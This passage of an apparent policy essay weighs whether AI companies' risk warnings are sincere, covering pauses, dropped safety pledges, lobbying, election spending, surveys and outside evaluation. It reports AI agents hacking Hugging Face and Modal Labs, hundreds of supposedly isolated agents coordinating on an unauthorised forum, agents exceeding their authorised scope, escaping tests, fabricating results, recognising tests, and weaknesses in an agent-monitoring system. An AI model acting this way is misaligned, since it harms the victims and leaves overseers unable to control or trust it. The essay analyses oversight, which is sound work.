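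The jump in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement does not show how much the delay cost, because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy its shares.

How much six weeks matters also depends on how fast the company now moves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks in a year and still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

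Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Tech Trenches complains that he does not say who will check that Anthropic waits even 14 days. The rule restricts Anthropic so little that a wish to impress Congress would explain it about as well as fear of the risks would.

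### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed failures it could hardly have ignored. In July its agents had broken into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Brockman said it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

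A company that cared only about profit would probably have done most of this. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was demanding information about security incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few businesses will pay for an agent that ignores its limits. Still, the pauses are informative because OpenAI, which has test results that outsiders have not seen, thought its control over its present models was poor enough to justify giving up time and revenue. The pauses are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since companies also act on ordinary safety defects, as carmakers do when they recall cars with bad brakes.

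### Promises the companies withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigned more dangerous models to higher safety levels with stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then it had set rough capability thresholds for level 4 but had not published the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that commitment.

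In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This makes the later delays less reassuring. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to pause even when that was expensive, while the new policy lets it continue when rivals are close behind, which is when a pause is most expensive. The desire for profit easily explains the change, but so does a sincere fear of what would happen if a less careful company took the lead.

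### "Someone worse would lead"

Amodei bases his defence of Anthropic on that fear. He argues that a careful company near the front can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, which leads rivals to copy them. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His critic thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate, because rivals join the race to superintelligence as well as the race to behave well.

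More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition stating that no laboratory can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value racing while the other slows down at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if they both slowed down.

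The comparison is less flattering to the companies than they may intend, because it assumes that each would rather race alone than slow down together, and so that the prize for winning outweighs the added danger. A leader who feared his own models nearly as much as his rivals' might value racing alone at only 2.5, less than he values slowing down together. He would then slow down if he could be sure that the other company would too. His main problem would be trust, so he should be very keen on inspections. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators are consistent with this view, although thezvi says neither has given them the full access it promised.

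The defence is also a better reason to refuse a long pause than a short one. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's halt could use up the lead. But Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and still completed its record share sale that November, so a leading company can evidently slow down alone for a while without ruining itself.

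Any company can justify racing by saying that its rivals are worse, and a leader might race whether he sincerely fears AI or is indifferent to its risks. But if he races only because others do, he should want a strong law that binds all of them. Legislators can check whether he asks for one in private as well as in public.

### What they lobbied for

Anthropic first registered to lobby the US government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 that summer quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report on federal disclosures. From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each, according to the filings described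 in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their nine-month totals were $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

These totals can't show whether a company lobbied for or against strict rules. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that even the listed topics do not reveal which side a company took. A legislator has to look at what the companies asked for to find out.

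In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. The lobbying was consistent with the proposals OpenAI had published that May, though it looks hypocritical. Those proposals reserved strict rules for future systems and spared the products OpenAI was selling.

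A year later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including giving the state less power to act before any harm had happened. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill, and Meta and Google opposed it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

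OpenAI has kept asking for light rules. According to Exame, it proposed regulatory relief in March 2025 in return for cooperation with the US government. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that he favoured a "lighter touch regulatory stance" because the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. The next month he called for limits on superintelligence. Someone can reasonably hold both views, but the November memo set no numerical threshold and named no body to enforce one, so it committed OpenAI to very little.

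Anthropic's record is better until October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill the company had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would seriously hurt or kill over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the suspension, CNA reported, and no other federal agency could halt a model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate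 if there was no strong federal law.

Experts disagreed about how bad the draft was. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with offering more than its rivals had, but thought it weaker in some key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that it would protect people less than existing law does, because courts would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, and states would lose powers to stop a dangerous model. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects these reactions and concludes that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

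Bullock's kinder explanation is that someone who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if he did not trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic has grounds for that distrust, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the part on state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states could add to.

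Anthropic's public and private positions on liability agree. Cimino said the draft preserved liability under state common law, and Amodei wrote that obeying a new AI statute should not shield a company from being sued. But the draft's approach to blocking models does not fit Amodei's defence that he is trapped in a race. A leader in that position should want a law that can stop every company in the race, and Anthropic circulated a draft that was weaker than a bill already in Congress.

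### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates), supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. Its nonprofit arm has opposed state AI rules and urged Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the super PAC raised $125 million in 2025 and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a total of $25 million. The money was the Brockmans' own, not OpenAI's, but he later signed the company's memo on keeping people in control.

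On the other side, Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written state AI safety rules and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary, 39 per cent to 35.

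By 20 October, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on federal races, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to CNBC's count in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but the election filings don't support that claim.

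Anthropic could easily afford the $40 million, which is about 0.05 per cent of what it raised from its share sale. But companies rarely pay to elect people who promise to regulate them, and publicity costs less, so the money is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wants regulation. It could also be an investment if the rules would burden its rivals more. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Anthropic has therefore helped to fund support for a legislator whose earlier bill it did not fully endorse.

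Brockman may have begun to act more in line with his company's warnings. In September he backed out of giving a further $25 million to Leading the Future's network, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But voters were turning against the industry by then, so the gift had also become a poor investment.

Meta's spending matches what Zuckerberg says. He opposes a coordinated slowdown, and Meta announced $65 million for two super PACs that work on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

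### Whether goodwill is enough

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company. He also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that has invited them in, noting that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

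Amodei could answer that delaying the share sale would not have made any model safer. But the sale has made future restraint harder, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who paid for growth and may resist the next delay. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in February fits Karpf's prediction, though the Mythos delay counts against it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Mother Jones that she did not expect the risks to be addressed without interventions that change companies' incentives (*Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026). Amodei largely agrees. He has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He and Karpf disagree mostly about how far the companies should shape the law that replaces self-regulation.

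The companies made their largest sacrifices over dangers they had already seen, such as models that find security flaws or agents that exceed their instructions. A legislator should therefore give the warnings about cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents considerably more credence than they would deserve without those sacrifices. The companies' conduct lends much less support to forecasts of extinction or of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, because a leader who saw only a modest risk might also accept a six-week delay, and one who expected disaster could cite competition from rivals as a reason to continue.

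The claim with the least support is Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's written policy included a narrower version of that promise, but the company removed it in February, while competition was growing.

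## What can a government learn about the danger without taking the companies' word?

A government has some evidence that depends little on the AI companies, such as surveys of researchers and reports from victims of an attack. It also has evidence from employees who spoke up and from outsiders who examined models with a company's permission. Other facts, including what unreleased models can do, stay inside the companies unless someone discloses them.

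### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. It wrote to people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15 per cent of them (2,778 people) answered. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at about 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

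AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcomes. Their median answer was 10 per cent, which was higher than the median for the broader question. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The most worried researchers may also have been the most likely to reply. A legislator can conclude that many researchers take the danger seriously, but shouldn't treat either number as a measurement of it.

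In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters argue with one another for months. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range questions about world events. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

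AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on extinction, so we can't tell from these results whose long-range estimate is better.

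The International AI Safety Report 2026 pools published research instead of opinions. More than 100 experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio and released it in February, before the summer's incidents. They concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely escape was. They also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

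### What outsiders can test

Anyone can test a model that its developer has released for download. Outsiders can also buy access to a commercial model, but they need the company's help to switch off its safeguards or see it before release. Companies took part in 19 of the 22 risk assessments listed on METR's *Featured Research* page. The other three covered downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

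Governments have also depended on developers' permission to test models. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes ran their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under voluntary agreements with its developer. The model completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks for non-experts but 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

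Such results go out of date quickly, sometimes before the model is finished. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, thezvi writes that the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, found a substantial gap between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first examined and the final one. A law that requires a test therefore has to specify which version the testers get.

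METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is meant to put very different models on one scale. Its researchers time how long human experts take on many tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. For an early Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which was at the upper limit of what its tasks could measure.

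Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. At 80 per cent, the Mythos figure falls below four hours. His objection is a good one for work that has to succeed first time, but it matters less for a criminal who can fail unnoticed and try again. Four independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, give about a 94 per cent chance that at least one works. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that the measure is little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, though many readers used it for that.

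A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, but one that fails may still be dangerous, because the testers may have prompted it badly or overlooked the real danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it extremely likely that existing evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out everything a model can do. Alarming results therefore deserve more weight than reassuring ones, even when the same honest laboratory produces both.

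Rival companies can also test each other. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's public models, conducted with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, but both companies lose if the public comes to distrust AI, and neither tested the other's unreleased models.

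METR went further early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test models they used internally for the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents keep running inside a company without its permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

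### The Hugging Face break-in

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes. The public learned of it because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. It had not known during the attack what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

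OpenAI then brought in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised forum, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the summary in FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. The investigators' lower count is more reliable than the "thousands" of agents reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

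Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened before and after that week. The investigators state that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore trust their findings far more than an ordinary company statement.

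One of the three later wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. That it might be the last is a forecast, but it is hard to dispute that it was a major warning shot, since a leading developer lost track of hundreds of its agents while they attacked another company.

METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' AI agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases went unreported or how many times agents ran without trouble, so a government can't use the 44 cases to work out how common such behaviour is.

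### Does any of this show a risk of extinction?

El Louadi (2025), a sceptic, examines the usual argument for extinction risk in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace, become far more intelligent than people and pursue goals that kill them. He finds no instance of any of these steps in the record up to November 2025. He argues that human teams devised every major advance in AI and that performance rose smoothly with the computing power people chose to use. He classes lost jobs, biased systems and concentrated economic power as observed risks and superintelligence as a speculative one, and he thinks talk of superintelligence draws attention from the observed risks.

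Some of his evidence is weak. He cites shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Annual improvement fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose steeply. But scores on any exam level off as they near the maximum, which is why researchers keep writing harder ones.

Later evidence also counts against his claim that progress depends entirely on human effort and spending. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

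El Louadi's central point still holds. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and does not yet replace them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and nobody has shown that they wanted to hurt anyone. To cause human extinction, AI would need much greater abilities, goals that conflict with human survival, and enough power to defeat every attempt to stop it. The incidents and tests of 2026 are good evidence that abilities are growing and that control sometimes fails, but they offer little evidence that AI will develop such goals or gain that much power.

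The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for the sceptics too. If it would take much more capable systems to kill everyone, the world would look about the same today whether or not such systems were coming. Forecasts of extinction therefore rest mostly on argument, but outsiders have now checked events that support the warnings about cyberattacks and AI agents that disobey instructions.

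### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that outsiders don't, and they have less control over company policy than executives do. In July 2026, staff at the leading laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes the letter's statement that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace that research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, says more than 1,300 people signed.

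The letter is less independent of the companies than it may seem. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. In late July, nearly half of the signatories worked for Anthropic. Anthropic employees who signed by name were publicly agreeing with their boss, so they risked very little. Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, perhaps because they thought they had more to lose.

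Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such agreements after Vox reported on them. These sacrifices are strong evidence of sincerity, stronger than a chief executive's essay.

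They are weaker evidence that the two men are right. Coxon chose to work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he probably shared many of their assumptions, and he read much of the same evidence. Many colleagues with similar access stayed. A former employee's estimate of the chance of extinction should therefore carry little more weight than other experts' estimates. But a former employee who describes a test result or a disabled safeguard may be the only person willing to tell the government about it.

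### The New York hearing

Coxon and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Turner warned that companies were building an adversary that might one day be more powerful than China.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent witnesses, who spoke under oath. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, said three of the four had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported that Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, stayed away despite a subpoena and that the city began legal action.

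Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied "I don't know" and said it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of those was remotely acceptable. KSAT reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". She concluded that none of the four companies could put a number on the risk.

Dwyer's "I don't know" may have been the most accurate statement of the day, because no company has data from which to calculate such a figure. Amodei's 25 per cent was a personal guess. The rest of her answer was more useful to the council. She repeated what Altman had told the UN, that developers need a strong case for human control before they train a model. OpenAI was training models, so the council could have asked to see that case and asked who outside the company had checked it. It could also have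 asked how many times in the past year the company's agents had exceeded their permissions. An oath is useful for such questions because witnesses can answer them truthfully or falsely.

### What only the companies hold

Outsiders have found faults in written safety cases. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though this doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on internal test results, monitoring and other evidence that it had not made public, so a reader of the published report could not have settled the matter.

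Unreleased models matter most, because they can change how fast progress appears to be. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that an analyst who saw only released models could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no general acceleration. He thinks the internal models rule that argument out. A government that tracked only released models could not have determined whether the argument was right.

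Companies also control the first explanation of a near miss. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that explanation, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The difference matters to a legislator because a company can quickly fix a badly configured test, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a misaligned goal.

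### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately showed how a company's silence can reveal what it is hiding. Both assumed outsiders can check whatever a company shows them.

Suppose a test scores each company's model for safety from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each company wants to look as safe as possible. If no company publishes its score, the government assumes each model scores the average, 50. Every company with a higher score then gains by publishing. The companies still silent all score below 50 and average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average for the rest falls to 12.5, and this continues until only the companies with the lowest scores have reason to stay silent, so the government learns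 almost every score without requiring anyone to publish.

This depends on the government knowing that each company has a result to publish. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked out what happens when some companies may not have one. Suppose that in the example 25 companies in 100 never ran the test. Their models still average 50, and the government can't tell them from companies withholding a bad result. Companies that score below about 33 now stay silent. There are 25 of these, averaging about 17. Together with the 25 that never tested, they average about 33, so a company that scores just below that does better by saying nothing. If only one company in 100 lacked a result, the cut-off would fall to about 9.

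A law can therefore require particular tests and make companies register each one before running it, so that a government learns something when a company reports nothing. It should also require companies to report all the results, whether reassuring or alarming.

Trade secrets weaken the effect because they give honest companies a reason to stay quiet. If publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points would, companies that score below 20 say nothing, and the government can't tell whether they are hiding danger or protecting a method. Letting companies disclose trade secrets to a regulator in confidence reduces that harm, though the public then has to trust the regulator.

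The government also has to act on what it infers from a company's silence, because if it treats a missing result as a pass, companies with bad results have no reason to publish them. But it should consider innocent explanations too. The New York council could reasonably draw some conclusion from SpaceXAI's absence, though the company may have doubted that a city can compel it to appear.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

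Voluntary disclosure works poorly for near misses because outsiders don't know there is anything to disclose. A duty to report serious incidents fills part of that gap. Some states already require reports. Anthropic proposed a 15-day deadline in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But such a duty covers only what a company has noticed, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It also matters who decides which incidents are serious. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data.

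Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company chose not to report. The New York council is considering a bill that would give them a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties to people who report financial offences. A reward of that size could outweigh what an employee with valuable unvested shares stands to lose by speaking out.

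But a share of a fine rewards employees only when there is a fine. An employee may know that a model did something alarming in a test and that managers ignored it, even though no one broke a law. Protection against dismissal and lawsuits should therefore cover honest reports of serious danger as well as reports of crimes. It should also let employees show trade secrets to the regulator, since much of the evidence will contain them. Some reports will be mistaken or exaggerated, especially if there is a reward, so the regulator needs staff who can check them.

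### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators embedded in AI companies, with nearly the same access as employees, could spot an incident that managers missed and report it without risking their careers. They have produced useful findings in their first few months, working under terms that varied a good deal.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI's staff escorted them, and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the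 evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

Anthropic gave METR better terms for its study of how AI speeds up research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw the scores of unreleased models and interviewed staff. It could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had removed evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

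Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse. He may well be right, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. A reader of the redacted report can't tell the two cases apart, but a government examiner with the right to read the full version could.

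On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees a more permanent position, with company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, though some material may be redacted, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, they may also describe each redaction in general terms and say whether they think it is justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish anything.

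Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks the comparison weakens the company's case because banks get whole teams of examiners. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

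Evaluators can depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it, and Anthropic will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab with which they have other significant business. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research. An evaluator that offended them could lose both. A levy on all frontier developers, collected and distributed by a regulator, would end direct payment, and a legal right of access would prevent companies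 from cutting off evaluators that offend them.

Neither would increase the number of people who can do the work. METR and Redwood supplied the Hugging Face investigators and the evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, and METR also staffs the only top-tier team at Anthropic. If these two small organisations miss the same problem, few others could notice it. A government that wants a second opinion will have to hire and train its own examiners, and the companies badly want the same people.

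## Would the rules that leading companies request protect them from competitors?

Government examiners would need rules to enforce, and the leading companies are helping to write them. When companies ask for regulation, economists tend to suspect that the companies want to keep competitors out, and economists have described several ways regulation can do this.

### How an industry can gain from its own regulation

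In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries demand regulation and politicians supply it. A few large companies with a lot at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaigns, while each member of the public loses too little from a bad rule to fight it. Stigler concluded that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four benefits an industry might seek: subsidies, control over who can enter the market, restrictions on substitutes, and help in fixing prices.

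Some of the AI companies' requests could bring similar benefits. A licence for frontier development would control entry. Limits on open models would restrict a substitute for the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A joint slowdown could work like an agreement among rivals to limit output. But aircraft certification also controls entry, and few passengers would want to abolish it. We can use Stigler's theory to help predict who will ask for a rule, but not to judge whether the public needs it.

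Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a law adds $1 to a large developer's cost per customer and $5 to a small developer's. If the small developer's higher cost lets the market price rise by $3, the large developer makes $2 more per customer. If the price rises by less than $1, the large developer loses money on the change, so it benefits only if competition from small developers was keeping its prices down.

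Fixed costs produce the widest gap between large and small companies. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and audits. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance. A company with $500 million would spend 4 per cent, and one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent, which few businesses could survive.

Delay is different because its cost grows with the size of the business. If a mandatory wait cost each of these companies 1 per cent of its annual revenue, the largest would lose $500 million, which is 25 times its compliance bill, and the smallest would lose $500,000. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would cost the leading companies most, including Anthropic, so a wish to burden small rivals doesn't explain the proposal well. The wait could still help whichever company is ahead, because a follower that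 made a big improvement would have to wait too.

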